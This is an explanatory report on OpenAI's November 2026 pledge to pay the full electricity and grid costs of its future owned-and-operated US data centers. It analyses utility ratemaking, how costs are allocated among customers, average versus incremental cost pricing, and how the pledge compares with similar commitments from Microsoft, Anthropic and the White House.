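# OpenAI's pledge to pay the full electricity and grid costs of its US data centers

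## Who normally pays when a data center connects to the grid?

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI promised to pay "the full cost of the electricity we use" at the future US data centers it owns and operates, as well as the cost of the infrastructure needed to serve them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would also give financial assurances before major spending begins, to protect other customers if a project runs late, shrinks or falls through.

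The pledge can make a difference because US utilities do not charge each customer exactly what it costs to serve them. A utility adds up the cost of its whole system, and a state regulator approves a way of dividing the total among broad groups of customers. Adding a very large customer to one of those groups can raise or lower everyone else's bills.

Data centers are buildings full of computer servers and cooling equipment, and those now being built for AI are far larger than earlier ones. The power a site can draw at any moment is measured in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The facilities that companies began developing in 2023 draw hundreds of megawatts each, as much as the city of Cleveland, according to Martin and Peskoe (2025) in *Extracting Profits from the Public*. By the end of 2024, companies had started on gigawatt campuses.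 McHale and Wiseman (2026) estimate in *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* that one large data center can use more electricity than 80,000 households. They base this partly on a 125 MW site running at an average of 80 percent of its maximum. A one-gigawatt campus run the same way would use about as much as 660,000 households. OpenAI is contracting for 3.2 GW for its planned Georgia campus alone, to be delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to its *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*.

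Data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and the projections that McHale and Wiseman cite for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent. Steady growth between those points would put the 2026 share at about 6 to 8 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* cites a projection by the research firm BNEF that US data center capacity will pass 100 GW by 2030. Utilities have to order power plants years ahead based on forecasts like these, and the highest 2028 projection is almost twice the lowest.

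### The grid and its monopolies

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines deliver it to homes and shops. A large industrial customer such as a data center typically connects at high voltage and needs little of the distribution network, so most of the cost of serving it comes from generation and transmission.

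A second set of wires down every street would be wasteful, so states grant one company a monopoly over delivery in each area. For-profit utilities serve almost three-quarters of US retail customers, according to *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024). Most other customers buy from city-owned utilities or from cooperatives that belong to their customers. In return for its monopoly, a for-profit utility must submit its prices to a state utility commission, which must keep them "just and reasonable" for ratepayers, meaning everyone who pays those prices. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in ten. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and state commissions must let utilities pass those federally regulated costs on to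 customers.

Power plant ownership varies by state. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic models. In a vertically integrated state, such as Georgia, the same utility owns the plants, transmission and distribution. It forecasts demand, plans what to build and asks the state utility commission to approve the spending. If the commission finds the costs prudent, the utility recovers them through customers' rates, so customers carry much of the risk that a plant turns out to be unnecessary.

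In the other model, independent companies build and own the plants, and the utility buys power in a regional wholesale market. The market's operator ranks the plants' offers from cheapest to most expensive, accepts as many as it needs to meet demand in that hour, and pays all of them the price of the last one accepted. Some regions also hold capacity auctions, in which plant owners earn money for committing to be available at future peaks, whether or not their plants end up running. If a plant turns out to be useless, its investors stand to lose their own money. But a large new load can still raise costs for households by pushing up the market price that all customers pay.

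### How a rate case sets prices

The commission sets the utility's prices in a proceeding called a rate case. Ari Peskoe, a Harvard specialist in electricity law, describes two steps in Harvard Law Today's *How data centers may lead to higher electricity bills*. The commission first decides how much money the utility may collect from its customers in total, then how much of that comes from each type of customer.

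The total from the first step is the revenue requirement. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the national association of state utility commissioners, gives a formula for it, which in plain words is:

**revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return)**

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of equipment over its working life. The rate base is what the utility originally paid for the plants and lines now in service, minus the depreciation already charged. The allowed return is a percentage of that balance. The utility uses it to pay interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. NARUC calls the return authorized, "not guaranteed." A utility that overspends or sells less than it expected can earn less.

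Suppose a utility builds a power plant for $1 billion, depreciates it in equal parts over 30 years, and is allowed a 7 percent return. In the first year, depreciation is $33 million and the return is 7 percent of $1 billion, or $70 million, so the plant adds about $103 million to the revenue requirement before fuel and taxes. In the second year, the rate base falls to $967 million and the addition to about $101 million. The addition keeps falling each year, to about $36 million in the last. Over the 30 years, customers pay back the $1 billion plus a return of roughly $1.1 billion.

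In real programs, customers can pay a larger multiple of the construction cost. In December 2025, Georgia's commission approved 10,000 MW of new capacity for the utility Georgia Power, with 80 percent of it meant for data centers, at a construction cost of $16.3 billion. The commission's staff estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the coming decades, including interest and profit, Fortune reported. The multiple is larger than in the simple case above partly because the new gas plants will take more than 40 years to pay off.

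The formula also explains why utilities want data centers as customers. A utility only recovers its operating expenses but earns a profit on capital, so a customer that needs billions of dollars of new equipment raises profits for shareholders. Martin and Peskoe add that the utility starts the rate case, keeps the accounting records and employs the engineers whose studies justify the spending. Consumer advocates, industrial customers and the commission's own staff can file testimony and cross-examine witnesses, and a losing party can go to court, but they work largely from information the utility supplied. Utilities can also add some costs to bills without a full rate case, through a surcharge called a rider.

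### Dividing the total among customers

The second step is cost allocation. It follows the principle of cost causation, which holds that prices should reflect the costs a customer causes. Utilities usually apply this principle to classes of customers, typically residential, commercial and industrial, and rarely to a single customer. The utility's analysts sort costs by function, such as generation and transmission. They then identify whether each cost depends on the amount of energy customers use, how much power they draw at one time, or the number of customers to meter and bill. Finally, they divide each cost among the classes using a corresponding measure. NARUC calls this a zero-sum game because a commission that reduces one class's share must increase another's.

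Utilities usually divide the cost of power plants among customer classes by each class's share of peak demand, because they need enough plants to get through their busiest hours. *Large Load Policy Guide* (Whited, Cherry and Schadler, 2026), written for New Mexico's utility commission, lists the common versions of this "coincident peak" method. 1CP uses only the hour of highest demand in the year, 4CP uses the monthly peaks of the summer, and 12CP uses the peak hour of each of the twelve months. Under 12CP, if households account for half of the demand in those twelve hours, they pay half of the cost.

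None of these methods depends on which customer a plant was built for. Whited and colleagues say that utilities have historically pooled most generation costs and spread them over all ratepayers, which is how the cost of a plant built for one customer gets onto household bills. Suppose a utility's demand averages 10,000 MW over the twelve monthly peaks, half of it from households, and its existing plants cost $1 billion a year in depreciation and return. Households pay $500 million of that. If a new data center draws 1,000 MW at every peak, the total rises to 11,000 MW, of which households make up 45.5 percent and the data center 9.1 percent. How much households then pay depends on how many new plants, each like the $1 billion plant above, the utility has to build.

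| New plants built | Yearly cost of all plants | Data center's share | Households' share | Change for households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $91 million | $455 million | −$45 million |
| One | $1,103 million | $100 million | $502 million | +$2 million |
| Two | $1,207 million | $110 million | $548 million | +$48 million |

If two new plants are built, the data center's owner pays $110 million in the first year toward plants that cost $207 million. That payment covers its bill in full, and households and other customers pay the rest. If no new plants are built, the same method saves households $45 million, because the data center takes on part of the existing costs. Other customers pay more when new capacity costs more per megawatt than the existing system does on average, so it matters a lot whether "full cost" means average or incremental cost.

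Another weakness of peak-based methods is that a customer who can guess the peak hours and cut its use in them gets a smaller share of the cost, even if it runs at full power for the rest of the year. This is harder to do with twelve peaks than with one. Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that such cuts can lower power prices for others, but everybody else has to pay the infrastructure costs that the customer avoids.

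Transmission lines raise the same problem. New customers often pay up front for equipment that serves them alone, such as a substation, though many utilities waive part of the charge because they expect future sales. Costs for the shared network are handled differently. In July 2024, Virginia's largest utility asked to build a $23 million transmission project for a new large data center. The commission's staff concluded that without the data center's request for power, the utility "likely, if not certainly" would have had no reason to build the project yet. The utility still planned to recover the cost through its general transmission charges. Martin and Peskoe found that households pay about half of those charges. Across Maryland's three for-profit utilities, households pay an average of 66 percent of transmission costs. Those shares may have been reasonable when utilities built lines mainly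 for growing towns.

### When a new customer lowers bills

Regulators have traditionally welcomed new customers because they help cover a utility's fixed costs (first row of the table). Lines, plants and offices cost much the same whether the utility sells a little more or a little less electricity, so each additional sale leaves less for other customers to cover. Data centers should be especially helpful because their steady, round-the-clock demand keeps expensive equipment in use.

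There is evidence that it has worked. Beer and colleagues at the consultancy E3 reviewed 11 studies and found no sign that other customers had been subsidizing data centers under existing rates. An earlier E3 study of Amazon data centers in four utility territories found that each site brought in an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the 11-study review and read it before publication, which calls for some caution. A more important limit, which Beer and colleagues acknowledge, is that most of the studies are retrospective and mainly cover years when data centers were smaller and grids had more spare capacity.

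McHale and Wiseman doubt that the old assumption, that a large new customer helps spread a utility's existing costs, holds at the scale of data centers. A factory that joins a large utility is one of thousands of customers with different habits, and the utility may hardly need to build for it. A utility that builds mostly for data centers, as Georgia Power now does, is taking on new costs more than spreading old ones. The past surpluses and the present worry can therefore both be real, because the surpluses arise where new customers require little construction and the worry arises where data centers drive most of it.

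Outsiders often cannot tell who pays at a given utility. Neuman (2026) reported for NPR in *AI data centers* that it is difficult to determine how much residential customers benefit and how much they pay. In Mississippi, customers had already paid about $38 million for data-center-related investments by March 2026, according to Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark*, but confidentiality there hides whatever the large customers contributed in return.

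Georgia's commission tried to secure the benefit in advance. Georgia Power agreed to use revenue from new customers to put "downward pressure" on rates from 2029 through 2031. This is worth at least $8.50 a month to a typical household, which now pays more than $175. The saving is measured against what the bill would otherwise have been, so the bill can still rise. The commitment covers three years of the four decades over which customers will pay for the plants.

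## What did OpenAI promise, and which data centers does it cover?

OpenAI calls its promises of November 5 a National Community Compact. They apply to every future campus that the company owns and operates in the US. A campus is a large data center site, including its buildings and power equipment. OpenAI will also write a local compact for each campus, with the same basic commitments plus others that reflect local priorities. OpenAI's announcement, which Slashdot reproduces, covers electricity in only two sentences, and the extent of the pledge depends largely on how one reads them.

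### The energy clause

OpenAI promises to pay "the full cost of the electricity we use." On the narrowest reading, this means paying the utility's bill, which every customer has to do anyway. On the widest, it means paying every extra cost that the campus adds to the power system. In the earlier example with two new power plants, the narrow reading would come to $110 million a year and the wide one to $207 million. It is also unclear whether "we use" covers the power that a utility reserves for a customer. The utility has to be ready for the most that the customer might draw, even when the servers are idle, so part of the cost depends on that maximum rather than on the electricity used.

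In the same sentence, OpenAI commits to pay for "the infrastructure needed to serve us." That clearly includes a substation or power line that serves only the campus. It is less clear how the promise applies to shared equipment, such as the $23 million transmission project in Virginia. If OpenAI were the customer there, the promise, read strictly, would require it to pay the whole amount instead of splitting it with households.

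It is also unclear whether this clause covers power plants. They are infrastructure in the ordinary sense of the word, and OpenAI's January pledge named new generation, but this clause doesn't mention it. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, paraphrases OpenAI as saying it will pay for the "additional infrastructure" its sites need. "Additional" would suggest incremental cost, meaning the cost of whatever the utility would not have built otherwise, but one word in a reporter's summary is weak evidence.

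In the clause's second sentence, OpenAI promises to provide financial assurances before "major spending begins," to protect other customers if a project is "delayed, reduced, or canceled." Such an assurance is usually cash, a bank's letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee, which the utility can draw on if the customer fails to pay. Utilities order turbines and transformers years before a campus uses any power, so an assurance provided only when the servers arrive would not cover the riskiest period.

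OpenAI does not say in the clause how large the assurances will be, or whether "major spending" means the utility's spending or its own. The three events it lists also seem to apply only to unfinished projects. A campus could open on time at full size and then close after ten years, while customers in Georgia will be paying for that state's new gas plants for more than 40 years. A broad reading of "reduced" could include an early closure, but OpenAI does not say so. Even so, this is the most concrete part of the clause, because a regulator can check whether a bank guarantee exists and how large it is, while the meaning of "full cost" is open to dispute.

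OpenAI also promises a water plan for each campus, independent noise studies, published figures for water and electricity use, and yearly reports on hiring and apprenticeships. It says it will not use nondisclosure agreements with public officials, apart from narrow protections for matters such as security and trade secrets. Sataua, however, describes the Compact as ruling out these agreements only as a condition of discussions or negotiations. Residents will be able to learn from the electricity figures how much power a campus used, but not what OpenAI paid for it.

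### Which campuses count

The promise covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. Taken literally, that excludes data centers already running, buildings that OpenAI rents, and sites where a cloud company runs the servers for OpenAI.

Those exclusions cover much of what OpenAI uses or has planned. OpenAI announced its main building program, Stargate, in January 2025, aiming for 10 GW of US capacity by 2029. A year later, it reported in *Stargate Community* (2026) that its planned capacity was well past halfway to that goal. The statement lists partners at many sites: Oracle in Abilene, Texas, where the first campus is already running; Oracle and the developer Vantage in Port Washington, Wisconsin; and Oracle and Related Digital in Saline Township, Michigan. Microsoft builds other campuses for OpenAI. The Compact does not cover a site that a partner owns or operates, even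 if the site runs only OpenAI's models.

The planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, is the clearest candidate for coverage. OpenAI is designing and developing it and has itself contracted for the power. But OpenAI wrote in its July statement that significant work remained on the project's financing and "operating model." Companies often sell a building to an investor and rent it back. If OpenAI did that in Georgia, the campus would no longer fit the Compact's wording because OpenAI would not own it, though the company's separate promises to Georgia would remain.

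OpenAI may sometimes go further than the Compact requires, as in Ohio. The developer SB Energy is building a very large data center in Pike County, which OpenAI will rent rather than own. OpenAI still plans an Ohio Community Compact with specific public measures, and a yearly report that will include the project's energy use. Whether residents also get the energy promise depends on what the local compact includes.

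There is a reasonable case for the limit, because the owner of a data center normally signs the contract with the utility and posts the guarantees, so OpenAI cannot promise by itself what Oracle or Vantage will pay. But a tenant as large as OpenAI could refuse to rent from a landlord who doesn't protect ratepayers. OpenAI also made a promise in January for "every Stargate site," including those its partners were developing, and it could have repeated that scope in November.

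In the announcement, OpenAI says it is "committing to" the Compact "at the campuses we own and operate." But for AI infrastructure elsewhere, it says it believes people "should be able to count on" the same protections.

### From prices to costs

OpenAI had made similar promises several times before November, and both the sites and the substance changed along the way.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Sites | What OpenAI promised on electricity |
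|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Stargate Community | Every Stargate site | To pay its own way, "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices" |
| July 22 | Georgia statement | The Effingham County campus | Residents' rates "will not go up" because of the project, and OpenAI pays the full cost of serving it |
| August 7 | Letter to the governor of Texas | "OpenAI-developed projects" | No shifting of infrastructure costs onto households or small businesses |
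| November 5 | Compact | Future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates | To pay the full cost of its electricity and infrastructure, with financial assurances |

The January pledge came closest to a general promise about other people's bills. OpenAI committed to "paying our own way on energy," but the pledge mentioned the effect on prices only in a clause beginning "so that," which could be read as either a guarantee or a statement of purpose. OpenAI added that the commitment would vary by region, from bringing in dedicated power and storage to paying for new generation and transmission. One approach it listed, "funding the incremental generation and grid upgrades our load requires," is more specific than anything in the November clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted at the time that many details were still unclear.

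OpenAI's January examples of "paying our own way" differed by site. In Wisconsin, its partners were to cover all the power infrastructure investment through a dedicated electricity rate. In Michigan, the utility DTE would serve the campus mostly from existing power plants, and the project would pay for a new battery. In Milam County, Texas, SB Energy planned to build most of the power supply itself.

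In its Georgia statement, the plainest of them all, OpenAI wrote that "electricity rates will not go up for residents because of this project," and promised separately to pay the full cost of the infrastructure and electric service. It also promised an annual public audit of its commitments by an independent firm. The Compact's common commitments include a yearly public report, but OpenAI's summary of them does not mention an independent audit of what it pays for electricity.

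Two weeks later, OpenAI shifted its emphasis to costs in a letter to Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had set out standards for data centers in the state. OpenAI (2026) promised to structure its projects so that "project-driven infrastructure costs are fully funded." The heading above that sentence is about OpenAI paying its own way, but the sentence itself does not specify who would provide the funds. OpenAI also did not offer to pay for new power plants, only to "work to support" new generation with utilities and the state's grid operator. The promised protection covered households and small businesses, so a factory or large store could still pay part of the cost.

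On November 2, OpenAI also announced that its future campuses would cut their electricity use when the grid was short of power, and repeated that families and small businesses should not have to subsidize a campus, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). Geman's *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (2026) reports that the program applies to campuses that OpenAI "directly develops." Three days later, the Compact covered sites that OpenAI "owns and operates." The two criteria will often cover the same campuses, but they differ because a company can develop a campus and leave the ownership to someone else.

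A promise about costs is often, but not always, narrower than a promise about prices. The example from the previous section shows why. In that example, households paid $500 million a year toward a utility's power plants before a data center arrived.

In the case with two new plants, the data center's owner pays its full bill of $110 million, and households pay $48 million more than before. On the narrow reading of "full cost," the owner has kept a promise to pay its full cost but would have broken a promise not to raise prices. If "full cost" means the full $207 million for the new plants, households go back to paying $500 million and the owner has kept both promises.

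If no new plants are built, households do better under a promise to pay costs than under a promise not to raise prices. An owner that promises only not to raise prices could pay nothing toward the existing plants, and households would still pay their $500 million. If it promises to pay the average cost, it contributes $91 million and households save $45 million. So changing the promise from prices to costs doesn't necessarily weaken it.

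The difference between a promise about prices and a promise about costs matters most in states with competitive wholesale markets, where a data center can pay all its own costs and still raise the market price. A promise about prices would cover that increase, but a promise about costs probably would not. OpenAI's unqualified statement about rates is easier to keep in Georgia, because Georgia Power does not depend on such a market. In Texas, which has one, OpenAI promised not to shift infrastructure costs but made no promise about prices. This difference may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with OpenAI choosing its wording carefully.

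The best argument for the November wording is that a promise about costs is easier to check than one about prices. Fuel, storms and worn-out equipment raise electricity prices as well as data centers, and nobody can observe what prices would have been without a particular campus. Auditors can compare the cost of a substation with what OpenAI paid for it, but this only helps once OpenAI and the utility have agreed on which costs count.

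### Before and after the election

OpenAI published the Compact on a Thursday, two days after the midterm elections, in which voters in many towns backed limits on data centers. The company says it was working on the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). It told Fortune that the Compact had been in the works for months and collected pledges it was already making at its campuses (Gioino, 2026, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*).

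The earlier statements mostly support this. OpenAI had promised to pay its own way since January, and by July it was planning a "Georgia Community Compact," so both the central idea and the name were more than three months old on election day. OpenAI had also put the energy pledge in writing in January, July and August, which fits less well with its statement to Fortune that the Compact was the first time it had put a number of these pledges in writing. That may still be true of the other pledges.

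The Compact adds financial assurances, which OpenAI did not mention in its January pledge, its July statement on Georgia or its August letter to Texas. Two days before the Compact, 87 percent of voters in Perry, Ohio, had backed a measure requiring large developers that seek tax breaks to post financial guarantees. Utilities have long asked risky customers for collateral, so OpenAI did not necessarily take the idea from Perry.

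OpenAI also presented the Compact as a response to voters. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on the day of publication that after the elections "we need to listen and respond with concrete action," as Sataua reports. Although the text was months in preparation, it seems most likely that OpenAI picked the publication date for political reasons.

### The rules OpenAI wants for everyone

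Along with the Compact, OpenAI published a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint with proposals for federal, state and local governments. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), these would protect residents regardless of who builds a nearby campus. The Blueprint therefore matters more than the Compact for sites the Compact leaves out, but only if governments act on it.

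Its central proposal on electricity is for state utility commissions to require protections for other customers. A commission can bind the utility and every large customer it serves, including the landlords from whom OpenAI rents. Such a requirement would also remove a disadvantage for companies that volunteer to pay more, because competitors would face the same costs. Both OpenAI and households therefore have good reason to want one.

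OpenAI also proposes easier grid connections for campuses that agree to cut their electricity use when power is short. Supplying these campuses may require fewer new power plants and lines. In Georgia, OpenAI has agreed to make up to 1,000 MW available for such cuts, almost a third of the 3,200 MW it has contracted for. Easier connections would benefit the company directly, since waiting for one can delay a campus, and the revenue from it, for years.

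Faster transmission upgrades, another item in the Blueprint, would help data centers and could help other customers by letting cheaper power reach them. But without a rule on who pays for the upgrades, faster construction could bring charges like those in Virginia to households sooner.

The proposed clean-electricity tax incentives would have taxpayers cover part of the cost. A tax credit for a solar farm or battery, for example, lowers the cost of building it and reduces federal revenue. If a data center's owner pays the rest, ratepayers are protected, but the company has not paid the full cost, and most ratepayers also pay taxes. There can be good reasons for the subsidy, such as lower emissions.

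OpenAI also wants the terms of local deals to be public and wants governments to be able to recover tax benefits from developers that break their promises. Public terms would help residents compare what a company says with what it has signed. Recovered tax benefits would go to the town or state, not the utility. If a developer abandoned a half-built campus, the town could get its taxes back while electricity customers still paid for an unneeded power plant, unless the utility held separate guarantees.

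### How the promise compares with others

In January 2026, a week before OpenAI's Stargate Community pledge, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set rates for its AI data centers that cover the full cost of new generation, transmission and grid upgrades. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) found OpenAI's version very similar. Microsoft named new power plants, which OpenAI did not do in the Compact. However, Microsoft promised only to ask for the higher rates, which regulators have to approve. Its pledge also covers some sites that the Compact does not, because OpenAI wrote in January that the pledge applies to the AI campuses Microsoft builds for OpenAI.

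Anthropic, a competing AI developer, went further on prices in February 2026. It promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to bring new generation online to match their demand. Where the new generation is not yet running, Anthropic said it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices for other customers, and cover that amount. This addresses price effects that a promise about costs tends to miss, but the estimate is difficult because it requires working out what prices would have been without that demand. Anthropic was less definite about existing data centers where it only rents capacity, saying it was still exploring how to handle them.

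The most important comparison is with the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which OpenAI signed on March 4, 2026, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI. The companies agreed to build, bring or buy the new generation their data centers need, and to pay the full cost of it. They also agreed to pay for the upgrades needed to deliver the power, and to negotiate separate rates with utilities under which they pay for the new plants and lines whether or not they use the electricity. Other commitments covered local jobs and making backup generators available to the grid in emergencies. It is unclear how binding these terms are, but they apply equally to Google, which made another pledge for Wyoming on the day OpenAI published the Compact. The White House expanded the pledge in July, while Congress worked on putting similar protections into law (Patel, 2026, *White House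 Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*).

OpenAI has already promised more on new power generation than the Compact suggests. The November clause alone leaves unclear whether "infrastructure" includes power plants, but in the March pledge OpenAI plainly committed to paying for them. Oracle also signed, which matters because it is OpenAI's partner at several campuses that OpenAI does not own.

Anthropic is the only one of these companies that offered to estimate the increase in electricity prices and pay it. OpenAI flatly assured its Georgia neighbors that their rates would not rise because of the campus, but its energy clause does not include that assurance for its other future campuses.

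If a project is canceled, the March White House pledge requires the company to keep paying for plants and lines it no longer uses, which protects other customers as long as the company is able and willing to pay. Under the Compact, the utility could draw on OpenAI's financial assurances if OpenAI didn't pay. That protection is useful because OpenAI is a young company that plans to spend enormous sums on data centers, provided that the guarantee is large enough and comes from someone who could still pay if OpenAI could not.

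## What does "the full cost" include?

Financial assurances can protect other customers only from costs that a campus owner has agreed to pay, so both of OpenAI's promises on electricity depend on what "full cost" means. A new campus can cause at least six kinds of cost, which the table lists in order from the easiest to trace to a single customer to the hardest.

| Cost | Who usually pays | Does the Compact clearly cover it? |
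|---|---|---|
| Electricity through the campus's meter | The campus | Yes |
| Its own substation and line | Mostly the campus, though many utilities waive part of the charge | Yes |
| Upgrades deeper in the shared network | All customers, through transmission charges | No |
| New power plants and reserves | All customers, through rates or capacity prices | No |
| Pipelines that supply new gas plants | All customers, usually through fuel charges | No |
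| Backup and balancing | All customers | No |

### From the meter to the wider grid

A meter records all the electricity a data center uses, so any dispute is mostly about the price. When demand grows, a utility may have to run older, less efficient plants for more hours, which raises its average fuel cost. It usually charges all customers that same average, so other customers pay some of the increase even when the data center has paid its bill.

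A substation that serves only the campus is almost as simple. McHale and Wiseman would add the protection and sensing equipment that grid operators require for that connection. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reads the Compact as covering new overhead power lines, among other items, but doesn't distinguish the campus's own line from a shared one. OpenAI was more specific about the Ohio site it plans to rent, writing that the developer SB Energy will pay for the "grid upgrades and new transmission lines" the data center needs and that none of the cost will shift to other ratepayers in the region.

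The cost of power plants is harder to assign to one customer because electricity from all of them mixes on the grid. Utilities also need more capacity than their highest expected demand, in case plants break down. If a utility plans for a 15 percent reserve, a 1,000 MW campus creates a need for 1,150 MW of plants, and a company could pay for only the first 1,000 MW and believe it had paid in full. Georgia's rules leave less room for such underpayment than the Compact does. McHale and Wiseman report that Georgia Power may charge customers of 100 MW or more for any costs it incurred "in serving or preparing to serve" them, and the rule explicitly includes generation.

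The pipeline nearest a new gas plant may already be full. Pipeline companies usually expand only after someone signs a long contract to pay for the added space, whether or not any gas flows. If a utility signs, it normally passes the payments on to all its customers. The gas plant couldn't run without the pipeline, but the pipeline may start hundreds of miles from the campus and belong to a company that has no dealings with OpenAI, so it would be hard to describe as infrastructure "needed to serve us."

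The costs of backup and balancing are the hardest to assign. Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second, so grid operators pay some plants to stand by and adjust their output. McHale and Wiseman note that training an AI model makes a data center's demand fluctuate rapidly, while running a finished model does not. Sudden disconnections can be worse. When 60 data centers near Washington, DC, dropped off the grid at once, the grid operator and the local utility had to cut the output of power plants to prevent a possible chain of blackouts. Standby plants protect everyone on the grid against unexpected problems, so nobody can say exactly how much of their cost belongs to one campus.

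A campus can also lower these costs. OpenAI's plan to cut its demand when the grid is under strain could reduce the reserves a utility needs, although it would not help when a campus's demand drops unexpectedly.

### Average cost and incremental cost

Even if OpenAI accepted all six costs, it could calculate its share in two ways. Under average-cost pricing, a customer pays its share of all the utility's costs, old and new. Under incremental-cost pricing, it pays only the costs that its arrival adds.

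Suppose a utility serves a peak of 10,000 MW and its capacity costs $200 a year per kilowatt (a thousandth of a megawatt), or $2 billion a year. To serve a new 1,000 MW campus, the utility has to add capacity at $300 per kilowatt, or $300 million a year. The total is now $2.3 billion for 11,000 MW, an average of about $209 per kilowatt. The table compares this with a case in which the new capacity costs only $150 per kilowatt.

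| Yearly amounts | New capacity at $300 per kW | New capacity at $150 per kW |
|---|---|---|
| Average pricing: campus pays | $209 million | $195 million |
| Average pricing: everyone else | $91 million more | $45 million less |
| Incremental pricing: campus pays | $300 million | $150 million |
| Incremental pricing: everyone else | No change | No change |

As in the earlier example with new power plants, average pricing lowers other customers' bills when new capacity is cheap and raises them when it is expensive.

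The general rule for average pricing, with *N* for the existing peak and *n* for the campus, is:

**extra cost for others = N × n ÷ (N + n) × (cost of new capacity − cost of existing capacity)**

In the example, 10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 11,000 is 909 MW, which comes to $91 million at an extra $100 per kilowatt. The result is zero when new capacity costs the same as old capacity.

The cost to other customers grows with the size of the campus. If new capacity cost this hypothetical utility $300 per kilowatt, a campus as large as the 3,200 MW one planned in Georgia would cost its other customers about $242 million a year under average pricing.

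### The case for the average

State commissions have mostly charged average costs, on the principle that customers who contribute equally to the need for new plants should pay the same price. If factories already on the system cut their demand by 1,000 MW, the utility could skip the new plants just as if the campus had never come. In that sense, the factories cause the expense as much as the campus does. Average pricing is also easier to administer, because a utility can read its total costs from its accounts, whereas incremental pricing requires an estimate of what it would have built without the campus.

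There is also some evidence that growth has helped other customers in the past. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), from a research institute funded largely by utilities, estimates that data centers caused average US retail rates to fall modestly between 2015 and 2024. Companies may choose to build where power is already cheap, so the researchers used a statistical method meant to correct for this. But Beer and colleagues mention a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates across a subset of US counties after the first data center arrived. Both results fit the formula, because spare capacity varies from place to place, and most of EPRI's data predate the gigawatt campuses.

 

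### The case for the increment

Economists usually want a buyer to face the cost its decision causes. Under average pricing, a company that values the capacity at $250 million a year would go ahead with the campus because it would pay only $209 million, even though supplying the capacity costs $300 million. Incremental pricing would stop that project or move it somewhere cheaper to serve. Strictly applied, though, the same reasoning means that every customer, including households, should face the price of new capacity. Charging that price only to newcomers requires a further argument about fairness.

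Consumer advocates have made that argument. Earthjustice (2025), an environmental law group, told Pennsylvania's utility commission that existing customers would otherwise pay for infrastructure that does not benefit them. Amazon, Google and the developer Vantage had testified that data centers can strengthen the grid for everyone. Earthjustice replied that it was unclear whether data centers would bring improvements that all customers could use, or would at best avoid making existing problems worse. McHale and Wiseman similarly argue that households should pay for transmission maintenance, replacement and their own share of growth, while the customers who create the need for large expansions should pay for those.

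Advocates also point to the gap between industrial and household electricity prices. According to AI Now Institute's *Cost causation*, large industrial users in Oregon, such as data centers, used to pay about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid 20. That gap alone doesn't prove a subsidy, because households need the local distribution network and large users mostly don't. To establish a subsidy, a regulator would have to compare each group's price with the cost of serving it.

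A 2025 Utah law explicitly adopts the incremental meaning by requiring a large customer's contract to cover all "just and reasonable incremental costs" of its service. OpenAI could have used the word "incremental" in the Compact.

Under strict incremental pricing, however, households gain nothing when new capacity is cheap. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, wants data centers to pay in ways that benefit all ratepayers, in exchange for faster connections. One way would be to charge them the higher of average and incremental cost. In the example, the campus would pay $300 million when new capacity is expensive and $195 million when it is cheap, so other customers could gain but never lose. A data center company could fairly object that it would bear all the extra cost when capacity is expensive but have to share the savings when it is cheap.

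### When several customers need the same upgrade

Incremental pricing works best for a data center off in its own corner of the grid, as the economist Severin Borenstein describes it in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026). Elsewhere, a new substation may help other customers now or later. A data center that needs no upgrade can still impose a cost by using spare line capacity that somebody else would have needed. For such reasons, Borenstein writes, grid operators generally spread these expenses across all users, often as a standard charge per megawatt-hour.

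Suppose a line has 500 MW to spare, and any demand beyond that requires a $60 million upgrade. Two companies each apply to connect a 300 MW campus. Either campus could connect alone without the upgrade, so each company can argue that the other caused it. If the utility charges whoever applied second, that company pays the full $60 million, even if it applied only a few days later. If the utility instead charges each company for the cost its campus adds, given that the other is coming, each owes $60 million, and the utility collects twice what the upgrade costs.

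With three such campuses, the same test gives the opposite result. If any one is taken away, the other two still need 600 MW, so the upgrade goes ahead anyway. Each campus's incremental cost is then zero, and all three companies could promise to pay their incremental cost in full while other customers paid for the whole upgrade.

A utility can avoid both absurd results by studying the campuses as a group and splitting the $60 million in proportion to their megawatts, but somebody has to choose that rule for sharing costs. The choice gets harder if the upgrade also replaces an aging line or serves a growing suburb. If more customers connect later, the utility also needs a rule for refunding those who paid first.

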